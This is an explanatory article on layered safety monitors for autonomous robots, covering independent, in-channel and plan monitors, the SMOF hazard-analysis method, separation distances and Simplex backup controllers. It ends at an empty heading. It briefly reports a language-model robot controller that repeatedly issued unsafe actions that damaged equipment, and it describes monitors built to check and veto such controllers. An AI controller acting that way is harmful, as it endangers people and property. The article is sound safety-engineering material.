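# Layered safety monitors for autonomous robots: independent monitors, monitors in the command channel and monitors of long-term plans

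## What a safety monitor is and where it can stand

A safety monitor is a dedicated component that checks whether a running autonomous robot is nearing a hazard and can intervene if it is. The rest of the robot's software, from task planning to motor commands, makes up the main controller. The monitor is there because the main controller will sometimes make mistakes. Researchers have designed monitors for tour-guide robots, convoys of trucks, swarms of drones and a robot that measures runway lamps at airports.

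*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, starts from two accidents with the same model of security robot. In 2016, one patrolling a shopping centre in Silicon Valley failed to detect a toddler who had fallen over, and drove into the child. In 2017, another fell down a flight of stairs in Washington and landed in a fountain. A sensor that covers the floor might have prevented the injury to the child, but it would not obviously have prevented the fall, since a descending staircase is a gap in the floor rather than an obstacle.

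Engineers do try to prove the main controller safe before anyone switches it on. Model checking, for instance, searches every state that a model of the system can reach. But an accurate model of a robot among people is hard to build, the number of states can be too large for any computer to search, and the surroundings can change in ways that the model doesn't include. A monitor has an easier task because it has to judge only the current run.

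### A robot in a laboratory building

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm fetches things in a laboratory building, where it shares corridors and workrooms with people. Somebody asks for a box of samples from the cold store, and the robot drives there, opens the door, picks up the box and brings it back. Its top speed is 1.2 m/s and it brakes at 1.0 m/s². Its monitor has a reaction time of 0.2 s, measured from when its sensors register a hazard to when the brakes engage. The people around it walk at 1.6 m/s.

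In this imaginary example with round numbers, people walk faster than the robot drives, so it cannot always get out of their way. A person covers 32 cm before the monitor has any effect, and the robot then needs another 1.2 s to stop from top speed.

### From a goal to the motors

Roboticists commonly divide the main controller into three layers. In Masson's account, the decisional layer computes a plan from a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings, with no guarantee of an answer by a fixed time. The executive layer converts the plan into a sequence of tasks, though some designs merge this layer with one of its neighbours. The functional layer carries out the tasks by reading the sensors, computing paths and commanding the motors. Each lower layer reports its results to the layer above, along with any errors it could not handle.

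For the laboratory robot, the plan might be "fetch box 12 from the cold store and take it to room 214". The executive layer turns this into driving to the door, opening it, driving to the shelf and grasping the box. The functional layer turns each of those steps into wheel speeds and joint angles, many times a second. The programs exchange messages through ROS, the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a widely used layer of communication software. The software that holds the purpose of a journey has little detail about the wheels, while the components that drive the wheels have no information about the overall task. A monitor therefore has only the information available where its builder puts it.

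Language models now fill some of these roles, and in a few systems nearly all of them. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), traces their move from the higher layers to the lower ones. They began as planners that chose among ready-made skills, then wrote programs that drive the robot, and in 2026 began to issue low-level commands themselves. By the survey's count, the share of robotics papers that dealt with a robot operated by a general-purpose AI agent rose from roughly 1% at the start of 2026 to 4.5% by October.

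A common design uses two models. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team describes an orchestrator that plans and an action model that moves the robot. The action model is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator checks the itinerary and the weather forecast and issues an instruction such as packing the rain jacket. The action model breaks that into movements of a few seconds each. The orchestrator also decides when one step has succeeded and the next can begin, so it does the work of the decisional layer and part of the work of the executive layer. Many humanoid robots use this two-model design, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Dong and colleagues judge that the design is weakest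 at deciding whether a step has succeeded. This affects safety too, because a robot that wrongly registers a box as gripped will drive off without a secure grip on it.

Other systems do not use a learned action model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every target position for a two-armed robot and used only conventional software to convert the targets into joint movements. It succeeded in only 22.48% of 2,100 simulated trials, but this beat all 40 published robot policies on the same benchmark. The model does far better on tasks that depend on memory. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports success in 737 of 800 episodes (92.1%), against 79.1% for another system that uses the same model only as a planner, though the two systems also differ in other ways. However, *Systematically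 Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that combining the model with learned controllers gave better overall results in several manipulation studies.

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real hardware after the model repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable actions, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They had the impression that the model understood the tasks more reliably than it executed them safely.

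### What the monitor observes, what rule it applies, what it can do

In the simulated trials, software between GPT-6 Astra and the robot rejected invalid targets. If the model specified a gripper height outside the permitted range of 0.7 to 1.565 m, or a position out of reach, the software returned an error message and the robot stayed still. Like a safety monitor, the software had a rule and a means of intervening, but it did not observe people or objects near the arm. Zhang and colleagues say that it guarantees neither safe nor collision-free motion. A permitted target can still have an obstacle in front of it, and in one episode the model knocked over a half-built tower while reaching for the next block.

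A useful description of a monitor has to cover what it observes, what rules it applies and how it can intervene. A monitor may simply compare a sensor reading with a threshold, or it may do something more elaborate. Masson discusses a design by Feth and colleagues that keeps an internal model of the surroundings and predicts how the situation will develop. Prediction gives earlier warning and leaves time for more sophisticated responses, but it also adds software that can be wrong, which is a drawback because the monitor is meant to work when other software has failed.

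Most rules have the form "if this, then that", such as "if the base is going too fast, brake". Some concern a combination of values at one moment. In one of Masson's case studies, a mobile robot arm made by Kuka must not be extended while its base is moving above a set speed. Other rules concern order, such as closing the cold-store door before leaving the room. The research field of runtime verification specialises in rules about order. Its monitors typically watch the events of a run and report whether the rule holds. An additional mechanism, runtime enforcement, can intervene by delaying or blocking an event that would break the required order.

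A monitor usually intervenes by shutting the robot down, but this can be dangerous. Masson cites a study by Malm and colleagues of accidents between people and robots, most of which involved crushing a person against an object. A robot that halts in that position keeps the person pinned. Stopping is therefore right only where standing still is a safe state, a condition in which the robot can remain without causing harm. A monitor must also leave the robot able to do its work, which is called permissiveness. Forbidding all movement would satisfy almost any safety rule but make the robot useless.

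### Inside the control channel or apart from it

Masson sorts monitors by their place in the architecture. Many are attached to a layer of the control channel. Monitors in the functional layer catch defective sensors and components that don't respond in time. Those in the executive layer can filter requests. In 2004, Py and Ingrand put a monitor between planning and execution that blocked erroneous requests and could interrupt actions already running. Monitors in the decisional layer check a plan against safety constraints, or guard against a faulty planner by keeping a second, differently built planner in reserve.

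The alternative is a component outside the control channel, with its own ways of observing the robot and intervening. Researchers have given it many names: "safety bag" (Klein, 1991), "safety manager" (Pace and colleagues, 2000), "guardian agent" (Fox and Das, 2000), "autonomous safety system" (2004) and "emergency layer" (2011). An early success was a tour-guide robot that Tomatis and colleagues ran for five months. One of the robot's protections was a monitor on separate hardware, which could observe and do little but could not be affected by faults in the main software.

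That is the bargain in general, as Masson describes it. Monitors inside the channel detect more and recover better, because they have the robot's map, its task and its intentions to work with, and can ask for a different plan instead of merely stopping. An independent monitor has fewer observations and cruder interventions, but it remains when everything else has failed. Its builders therefore keep it simple and hold it to a stricter standard. (A relative of the idea, the Simplex architecture, hands control to a simple, verified backup controller instead of just stopping the robot.)

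Kane and Koopman's scheme combines the two. After a rule violation, their system first tries a soft stop, which the main controller carries out. The soft stop may never happen if the main controller is faulty, so a reliable hard stop follows if the robot has not reached the safe state in time.

We can distinguish three kinds of monitor for the laboratory robot. An *independent monitor* is separate from the main controller, ideally with its own hardware, sensors and means of stopping the robot. An *in-channel monitor* receives commands or messages before they can continue to their destination, and can block, delay or change them. A *plan monitor* evaluates a sequence of intended actions, including their combined effects. For example, the robot is allowed to carry a bottle of solvent and to wait beside a hotplate, but doing both at once is unsafe. A monitor that examines one command at a time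 cannot detect that combination.

Much of what roboticists call monitoring is not safety monitoring. Dong and colleagues separate supervision, which checks whether a task is progressing as expected, from guardrails, which check whether an action or plan breaks a safety constraint and can veto it. Guardrails are safety monitors. Supervision mostly helps the robot complete its task, though a failed step that goes unnoticed can become a hazard later.

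Developers of robot models now recommend protection at several levels. In the model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends a reasoning model to check the meaning of an action, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and regulate force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The company's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but together they help prevent accidents. They help less when they fail in the same situations.

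### Separate parts and the last gate

A safety monitor can be independent, in-channel, both or neither, though the two terms are often mistaken for opposites. A monitor is independent if it shares no components, such as a processor, sensor or map, with the main controller. It is in-channel if commands must pass through it to reach the motors.

Woodman and colleagues built a monitor in 2012 that filtered commands to the motors and could stop the robot. Masson lists it among the independent monitors, but notes that it relied on the main controller's view of the world and so might share its errors. By contrast, the monitor that Kane and colleagues built for an autonomous research vehicle in 2015 stood outside the vehicle's software. It passively read messages on the vehicle's communication lines, so no command had to wait for its approval. The standard terms "inline", for a monitor within the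 system's own code, and "outline", for a separate one, do not establish whether a monitor is independent, because an outline monitor can still depend on the controller's sensors.

On the laboratory robot the combinations might look like this:

| Monitor | Shares parts with the main controller | Commands must pass through it | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS program that checks every speed command against the robot's map | Yes | Yes | The map is wrong for both programs |
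| ROS program that uses the same map and sends the controller a request to stop | Yes | No | The map is wrong, or the controller never acts on the request |
| Separate board with its own laser scanner and a switch that cuts drive power | No | No | The hazard lies outside the scanner's view |
| Separate board with its own scanner, wired between the controller and the motors | No | Yes | The hazard lies outside the scanner's view, or the board breaks and blocks every command |

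People tend to overlook the last row, in which a separate device controls the final gate before the motors. Every command must pass through this device, whatever has happened to the software upstream, and the device can reduce a speed as well as set it to zero. The gate adds a small delay to every command, and if it fails, the robot cannot move. Whether that is acceptable again depends on whether standing still is a safe state.

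The monitor's separation from the controller is also a matter of degree. The monitor may have its own processor but run on the same battery. Its scanner may be a different make from the controller's but sit behind the same dirty window.

### Avoiding collisions is not enough

All four monitors in the table could use a single rule, to keep away from obstacles. This is the natural first rule for any moving machine, but driverless cars have recently shown that it leaves out a lot.

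On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in the city (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in these incidents. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

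A car can be very good at avoiding collisions and still drive where it shouldn't. A closed lane with nobody in it yet counts as free road under a rule about distance. But the lane is closed because workers and machines may be around the next bend, and because the workers have planned their safety on the assumption that no traffic will come.

An earlier round of incidents suggests that avoiding one hazard can lead into another. On 18 May seven Waymo cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a recall filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the incidents to its software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing covers only the spring incidents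 and does not give the number of cars that made each mistake. California's regulator treated the November incursions as a recurrence.

The laboratory robot will have the same problem on a smaller scale if a colleague spills something in the cold store and puts a sign on the open door. The doorway and floor are clear of obstacles, so an independent monitor with a laser scanner would not stop the robot. An in-channel monitor could block the command to drive in if somebody has entered the closure in a map it can read. A plan monitor with the same information could reject the errand before the robot leaves its dock.

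In its filing, Waymo promised a remedy that covers both keeping the car out of construction zones and detecting when it is already inside one. The laboratory robot also needs a rule for each case, with a different intervention. At the door of the cold store, it can stop and wait. If it is already inside when somebody closes the room, stopping leaves it standing in the spill, possibly between a person and the exit.

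## Turning hazards into rules a monitor can check

The two rules for the closed cold store, one for a robot at the door and one for a robot already inside, came from thinking through a single incident. A designer who works only this way will cover only the incidents they think of. Safety engineers therefore start with a structured hazard analysis, in which they go through a description of the robot's work piece by piece and identify how each piece could go wrong. They keep the hazards that a monitor could prevent and restate each as a safety invariant, a condition on observable quantities that must always hold. LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory where Masson wrote her thesis, has a method called SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework) for turning these invariants into rules for independent monitors.

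### Listing the hazards

SMOF starts from HAZOP-UML, a technique based on hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). HAZOP dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. Analysts combine each parameter of a chemical plant with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". When they combine "flow" with "reverse", for instance, they consider what happens if the product runs backwards through the pipe.

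A robot has no such obvious list of parameters. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, takes the parameters from diagrams in UML, a standard graphical notation for designing software. The diagrams show the robot's tasks, the conditions each task depends on, and the messages and physical contacts between robot and user. Analysts then apply the guide words to every condition and message.

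*Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, by Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), reproduces some lines from the analysis of the Kuka robot, a mobile platform with an arm. In one step, the robot presents its gripper to a worker. Applied to this step, the guide word "later" means that the gripper arrives when the worker is no longer paying attention, and it may hit them. The analysts rated this "serious". For the laboratory robot, applying "early" to "release the box" would mean that the gripper opens before the colleague has hold of the samples.

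Going through every combination took less than half a person-month in each of Guiochet's three projects. One trained analyst did most of the work, and experts then checked it. For a robot that helps patients stand and walk, the analysis found every hazard that an expert workshop had found, plus some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

The main alternative is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed by Nancy Leveson. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures (*RL-STPA*, 2026). Analysts diagram the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive, then examine each command. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA*, lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous: the controller doesn't give it when safety requires it, gives it when doing so is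 unsafe, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or applies it too long.

Guiochet objects that STPA doesn't model scenarios of use, and that it represents people as controllers, which is unclear when the subject is a person interacting with a robot. But STPA is well suited to accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, 2026). For example, a language model might plan sensibly from an outdated report that the gripper is holding the box. STPA also produces safety constraints, so a designer could use its results in the next step just as well.

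### From a hazard to an invariant

Most of the combinations reveal no hazard, and a monitor can deal with only some of the hazards that the others reveal. The counts below for the Kuka robot come from Guiochet and from Masson and colleagues, and those for the robot that measures runway lamps come from Masson's thesis.

| | Kuka robot | Airport robot |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations examined | 2,520 | 1,623 |
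| Deviations that the analyst could interpret | 152 | 226 |
| Lines of non-zero severity | 100 | 97 |
| Distinct hazards | 28 | 10 |
| Safety invariants | 13 | 4 |
| Invariants the monitor could handle | 7 | 4 |

At the airport, operating rules dealt with five of the ten hazards. One rule requires the control tower to confirm that no aircraft will use the runway. The robot's mechanical design dealt with a sixth hazard, debris falling off the robot, and the monitor handled the other four. LAAS-CNRS has since applied SMOF to a third industrial robot, a livestock feeder from the farm machinery company Kuhn, according to the lab's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*.

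Some hazards translate directly into invariants. "The robot enters a prohibited zone" becomes a minimum distance to the zone. Others take more thought. If an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, somebody must clear the runway quickly, and the designers first wanted the robot to drive itself off. They would then have had to certify everything the drive depends on, including the navigation, the battery and the motors. They decided instead that the operator would fetch the robot, which works only if the operator can find it in the dark. The invariant became that the robot must not move while its communication link is down. (The list in LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* has a laxer version, in which the robot must not travel a long distance without the link.)

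Masson notes that no method exists for translating hazards into rules a monitor can check, and that it relies on the designer's expertise. I would be wary of any claim that such rules are "formally verified", because a computer can only check them against an invariant, and whether that invariant captures the hazard still depends on the designer's judgment.

Writing the invariant down can also show that a robot needs another sensor. The airport robot carries its light meter on an arm at its side, which has to pass 15 to 20 cm above the lamps. Its two original laser scanners sat low on the platform and could not distinguish a lamp from a person's legs. A monitor with only those scanners would have had to keep the robot away from both, so the robot could not have measured the lamps. The designers added a third scanner, higher up on the arm, which detects people but not lamps.

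### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

SMOF divides the states a monitor can observe into three kinds. A catastrophic state breaks the invariant, and the method assumes that the harm is immediate and irreversible. A warning state is one step away from a catastrophic state. All other states are safe, so the robot cannot go from a safe state to a catastrophic one without passing through a warning state, where the monitor intervenes.

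*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a robot that must never exceed 3 m/s. Its monitor applies the emergency brake above 2 m/s. The 1 m/s difference is the safety margin, which must be large enough for the worst case.

Suppose the laboratory robot's invariant is that it must not enter the closed cold store. At its top speed of 1.2 m/s, it travels 24 cm during the monitor's reaction time and 72 cm while braking, so the warning states must begin at least 96 cm before the door. A person walking towards the robot needs a larger margin, because they cover 2.24 m in the 1.4 s the robot takes to react and stop. For the robot to be standing still when they meet, the monitor must start reacting when they are 3.2 m apart. In a busy corridor, that would stop the robot constantly. At 0.4 m/s, 1.12 m is enough,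 so a designer might do better to slow the robot near people than to have it stop whenever someone comes within 3.2 m.

Each intervention in SMOF has an effect and may have preconditions. Locking a folded arm prevents it from extending, but doesn't help if the arm is already extended. Braking may work only if the speed has just entered the margin, because later too little of the margin may remain. The designer enters these effects and preconditions into the tool, which looks for a set of rules that assigns interventions to warning states and meets two requirements.

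The first requirement is safety, meaning that the robot can never reach a catastrophic state. The second is permissiveness, which in SMOF means by default that the robot can get from any state it reaches to every other non-catastrophic state. In the tool's temporal logic, the two requirements are AG ¬*cata* and, for every non-catastrophic state *s*, AG EF *s*. AG means "always, on every possible path" and EF means "on some path, eventually".

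### The arm and the moving platform

The Kuka robot's collision sensor protects the platform but not an arm that sticks out beyond it. The hazard is that the arm hits somebody while the robot is driving. Driving very slowly with the arm extended is tolerable, so the invariant is that the arm must be folded or the speed must be below a limit, V₀. The monitor observes the speed and whether the arm extends beyond the platform. It can brake or lock the arm in its folded position.

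Speed has three bands and the arm two positions, which makes six states:

| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | Safe | Safe |
| Within the margin, just below V₀ | Warning: lock the arm | Warning: brake |
| V₀ or above | Warning: lock the arm | Catastrophic |

If the arm is extended and the speed enters the margin, a little more speed would break the invariant, so the monitor brakes. If the robot is already driving fast with its arm folded, extending the arm would break the invariant, so the monitor locks it. In the remaining warning state, the arm is folded and the speed is within the margin, so the speed could cross V₀ at the same moment as the arm extends. Locking the arm prevents this too, and leaves the robot free to accelerate.

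With these rules the robot can still reach all five non-catastrophic states. To use its arm after a fast drive, it slows to below the margin, which releases the lock and lets the arm extend. The robot loses only the ability to stay within the margin with its arm out, because the monitor then brakes.

A person can work this out on paper, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Each of the three warning states can have neither intervention, either one alone, or both, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate sets of rules. SMOF arranges the candidates in a tree, tests them with the model checker NuSMV, and abandons a branch once it cannot lead to a solution. Machin and colleagues got three solutions for this example and chose the one in the table because the other two each had two states in which the robot could not remain.

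The guarantee applies to the rules in the model, but people can still make mistakes when they copy them. In the 2016 slides by Masson and colleagues, the printed code for this example has the triggers swapped. It brakes when the arm is folded and tries to lock the arm when it is already extended, which has no effect. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) removes one opportunity for such mistakes. Its monitor runs on the same definitions that the proof assistant Lean 4 uses to verify it, so nobody has to write a separate implementation. The paper includes a worked case study of collaborative assembly but leaves deployment on physical robots to future work.

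### When no set of rules is good enough

If the Kuka monitor could brake but not lock the arm, it would have to brake whenever the speed entered the margin, even with the arm folded, because it could not stop the arm from extending later while the robot was driving at full speed. This would be safe, but the robot could never drive faster than V₀. SMOF then reports that it has found no solution.

Masson describes four things that a designer can change: the interventions, the observations, the permissiveness requirement and the safety requirement. For the arm, the designers added an intervention, the lock. Adding interventions can be expensive because each one needs reliable hardware or software. The designers could also have dropped the requirement that the robot be able to drive fast, if its work didn't require it.

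Another of the Kuka robot's invariants limits its speed while it carries a box on its platform. Again, there was no acceptable solution when the monitor could only brake. In the model, a box could appear on the platform at any moment, so the robot could not drive fast even when empty. Machin and colleagues let the monitor observe the gripper as well, and assumed that only the robot's own arm puts boxes on the platform. The tool then found 32 solutions, but they all depend on this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover cases where a worker puts a box on the platform by hand.

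At the airport, the designers relaxed SMOF's permissiveness requirement, so that each state had to be reachable from the starting state but no longer from every other state. They did this because the monitor could keep the robot out of a prohibited zone only with a full stop, which left the robot stuck near the boundary until a person moved it.

Relaxing a safety rule is the least attractive choice. The Kuka robot must not tilt an open box too far, or parts may fall on somebody. Its monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not stop an already tilted gripper from picking up a box. One solution was to drop the rule inside the storage area, where the company considered falling parts less dangerous because they would not fall far. The designers also tried a lock that keeps the gripper from closing, which let them keep the original rule.

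According to LAAS-CNRS, a search often fails because the default permissiveness requirement is so strict. Masson's thesis adds tools that identify which states a safe set of rules makes unreachable, let the designer require only that the states needed for the robot's tasks stay reachable, and suggest new interventions.

Sometimes there are too many candidate sets of rules to search. A realistic model of obstacles around the airport robot had 94 warning states and two interventions, which gave about 4 × 10⁵⁶ candidates. The thorough search did not finish in a realistic time, and a faster one ended after four minutes without finding anything. Masson's team instead wrote the rules by hand, guided by a simpler model, and used NuSMV to confirm that they were safe and permissive, which is much easier than searching through every candidate.

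### Checking the rules against each other

SMOF handles each invariant separately, which keeps the models small enough for people to review. Rules that work alone can still conflict when combined. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it gets too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind gets too close. In a tight queue, the car would have to brake and speed up at the same time.

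The last step therefore merges all the models and looks for reachable states in which incompatible interventions are active together. The model checker detects direct contradictions, such as raising and lowering the same speed. Other conflicts don't show up in the simplified model, so the designer also lists pairs of interventions that must never coincide. The tool then checks permissiveness again, because an intervention for one invariant may block a state the robot needs for something else. The rules for the four airport invariants passed.

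The laboratory robot's rules might conflict. One rule could be to stop when a person is close, and another to leave a room that somebody has closed. If the cold store has been closed and a person is standing in its doorway, the robot must both stop and leave. The check would reveal this conflict before it happens, but the designer still has to decide which rule takes priority.

### Hazards that get no rule

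Machin and colleagues' method handles only invariants that compare observed quantities with fixed thresholds, and it assumes that the monitor's sensors are perfect. The rule "Do not hand a child a hot pan" is clear to a person but hard to express in this form. A thermal camera could measure the pan's temperature, but no sensor measures whether someone is a child. Height is a poor substitute, since an adult in a wheelchair may be shorter than a ten-year-old. The robot could also obey the rule and still endanger the child by putting the pan on a low table next to them.

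Some newer monitors check conditions against a description of the scene instead of raw measurements. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the monitor checks some conditions before each action and others afterwards. Such a rule could refer to a child, but it would be only as reliable as the software that identifies children. After any violation, this monitor halts the robot and rejects all further actions. By design, the planner cannot override it, but a robot that halts just before handing over the pan will keep holding it in front of the child.

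A monitor has no rule for a hazard that nobody listed. Guiochet says that no single technique finds every hazard, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model. By design, HAZOP-UML focuses on hazards from the robot's tasks and leaves others, such as electrocution, to existing standards, and its diagrams don't explicitly include surroundings such as the level of light.

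Suppose the laboratory robot drives through a thin film of solvent that nobody has reported, and its wheels spread it along the corridor. The robot is moving slowly, with its arm folded, and keeps its distance from everyone, so every invariant holds. Once somebody notices the trail, the team can add a line to the hazard table, but the robot probably has no sensor for wet wheels.

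## Building a monitor separate from the control software

A monitor that checks the rules from a hazard analysis must still work when the main controller has crashed or is issuing dangerous commands. The builder of an independent monitor must therefore look closely at everything it shares with the controller.

A second copy of the main computer, running the same program, would protect against a random fault such as a failed memory chip. But if the program is wrong, both copies will produce the same error. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to use different methods for the same job. For example, satellite and inertial navigation both give a vehicle's position but seldom fail for the same reason.

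### What to keep separate

| Part | Fault that separation guards against | On the laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The main computer crashes or responds too late | A small board that runs only the monitor |
| Power | The main supply fails or its voltage sags | A battery for the board, and brakes that engage without power |
| Sensors | A scanner is dirty, blocked or badly calibrated | A second scanner, mounted elsewhere |
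| Software | A shared library or message system has a bug | No ROS and no shared code |
| Stopping path | The main controller loses or ignores a request to stop | A switch that cuts drive power directly |
| Design team | Engineers make the same wrong assumption twice | Different people write the monitor, working from the hazard list |

Separating the monitor from the control software in one respect does little to separate it in others. For example, a monitor that runs on its own board but relies on the main controller's scanner still can't detect obstacles if a coat is covering that scanner.

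To find such links, the builder asks what happens to the monitor if each part it relies on stops working, and what happens if that part keeps running but supplies wrong data.

Failures in which a part stops working completely are the easier ones to handle. The motors can get their power through a relay that the monitor's board must actively hold closed, so that the relay opens and the robot stops if the board loses power. If the monitor instead had to send a message to stop the robot, a dead board would send nothing and the robot would drive on without protection. The monitor should likewise cut the power when no new scan has arrived from the scanner for, say, a tenth of a second.

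Wrong data is harder to catch, because a scanner with a smeared window still delivers its scans on time. The monitor needs something to compare the scans with, such as a recorded distance from the charging dock to a wall. A monitor can also respond to a bad sensor without cutting the power. Masson describes a "safety kernel" by Casimiro and colleagues (2014), which runs on a dedicated board and widens the robot's safety distances when a distance sensor is faulty.

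The monitor and the control software will always share some parts. In the laboratory robot, both depend on the same wheels, brakes and floor, and if the brakes are worn, separate electronics will not stop the robot in time. Each part added for the monitor can also break and stop the robot unnecessarily.

### How much distance the monitor needs

A separate stop is useful only if it comes early enough. In the worst case, a person walks straight towards the robot while the robot drives straight towards them. Let *p* be the person's speed, *v* the robot's speed, *t* the monitor's reaction time and *a* the braking rate. The robot takes *t* + *v*/*a* to come to rest, so the distance at which the monitor must start to react is

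S = *p*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The first term is the distance the person walks. The other two are the distances the robot covers before and during braking. For the laboratory robot at top speed, this gives the 3.20 m of the earlier example. Changing one value at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Case | Person covers | Robot covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 2.24 m | 0.96 m | 3.20 m |
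| 0.8 m/s | 1.60 m | 0.48 m | 2.08 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.16 m | 1.12 m |
| 1.2 m/s, reaction time 0.5 s | 2.72 m | 1.32 m | 4.04 m |
| 1.2 m/s, brakes half as strong | 4.16 m | 1.68 m | 5.84 m |

At top speed, the two approach each other at 2.8 m/s, so every extra tenth of a second of reaction time reduces the distance between them by 28 cm. Weak braking is a bigger problem: if a film of solvent on the wheels halves the robot's grip, a monitor set to 3.20 m will react much too late, even though every part of the monitor works.

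The formula also gives the robot's maximum speed for a given viewing distance. Where a corner limits the scanner's view to 2 m, that speed is 0.77 m/s.

None of these figures allows for sensor errors or missed detections. ISO 13855 (*Safety of machinery*, 2024) is the current standard for such distances. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula for the distance as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. K × T is the person's speed multiplied by the time until the machine is safe, which corresponds to the 2.24 m above. D_DS allows for people reaching over, under or through the protected zone, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. Z stands for further supplements.

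Two changes in the 2024 edition matter for a wheeled robot. Pilz explains that the calculation must now include any movement of the hazard relative to the person after the safeguard has responded. A builder therefore can't leave out the robot's own 0.96 m. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the British edition, also lists a new calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from an unknown direction.

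Suppose the laboratory robot's scanner sits at ankle height, where it detects legs but not an outstretched arm. If the builder allows 80 cm for the arm and 10 cm for measurement error, the distance at top speed grows to 4.10 m. A ceiling camera would detect the arm but has its own errors. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested one that uses a neural network to locate a robot and its operator. Calibration alone gave a position error of 5 cm (one standard deviation), and they suggest enlarging each outline by up to three times that. Enlarging both outlines by the full 15 cm adds 30 cm to the distance. They also warn against using the camera as the only safety system.

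ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, does not cover all of this robot, because its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes mobile platforms. The second part now includes speed and separation monitoring, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety. The builder can use that method for the arm, but needs another basis for getting the whole robot approved.

### Simplex: handing over to a backup controller

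Cutting the power is a crude response that can destroy some machines. The Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, instead hands control to a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. The main controller doesn't need to be verified, and a decision rule determines which of the two is in charge.

The rule must hand control to the backup controller before the robot leaves the recovery region, which is the set of states from which that controller can still keep the robot safe. Waiting until the robot is about to break an invariant can be too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

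For the laboratory robot approaching the closed cold store, the backup controller brakes in a straight line. At a distance *d* from the door, the robot is inside the recovery region if its speed is at most

*v* = √((*at*)² + 2*ad*) − *at*

At 96 cm this gives 1.2 m/s, the robot's top speed, so the warning states had to begin there. At 50 cm the limit is 0.82 m/s. A robot that passes the 50 cm point at 1.2 m/s will end up inside the room, although at that point it is still in the corridor and has not broken any rule.

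The builder can calculate the recovery region in advance, as here, or have the monitor simulate the backup controller from the current state many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues find that simulation works better for complex machines and changing surroundings. However, the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

The builder must also decide when the main controller gets control back. Some systems return control as soon as the state is safe again. Others keep the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the person having left the corridor. Waiting for this condition prevents the robot from braking, lurching forward and braking again.

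If a robot's main controller is a language model, Simplex lets the developer replace the model without verifying the monitor again, because the monitor's design does not depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues caution that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

One example of a separate monitor comes from a fighter aircraft, where the main controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the jets had carried since autumn 2014, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

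An aircraft cannot make itself safe by stopping in flight, so the device needed a manoeuvre. Although it was separate from the pilot, it had to use the same control surfaces, so a jammed elevator would have disabled both. Masson cites a related helicopter design by Arora and colleagues (2015), in which the safety system picks from a library of emergency trajectories computed before the flight. With this design, the developers do not have to certify the whole planner, but they must still certify whatever flies the chosen trajectory.

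### Checking the backup while the robot runs

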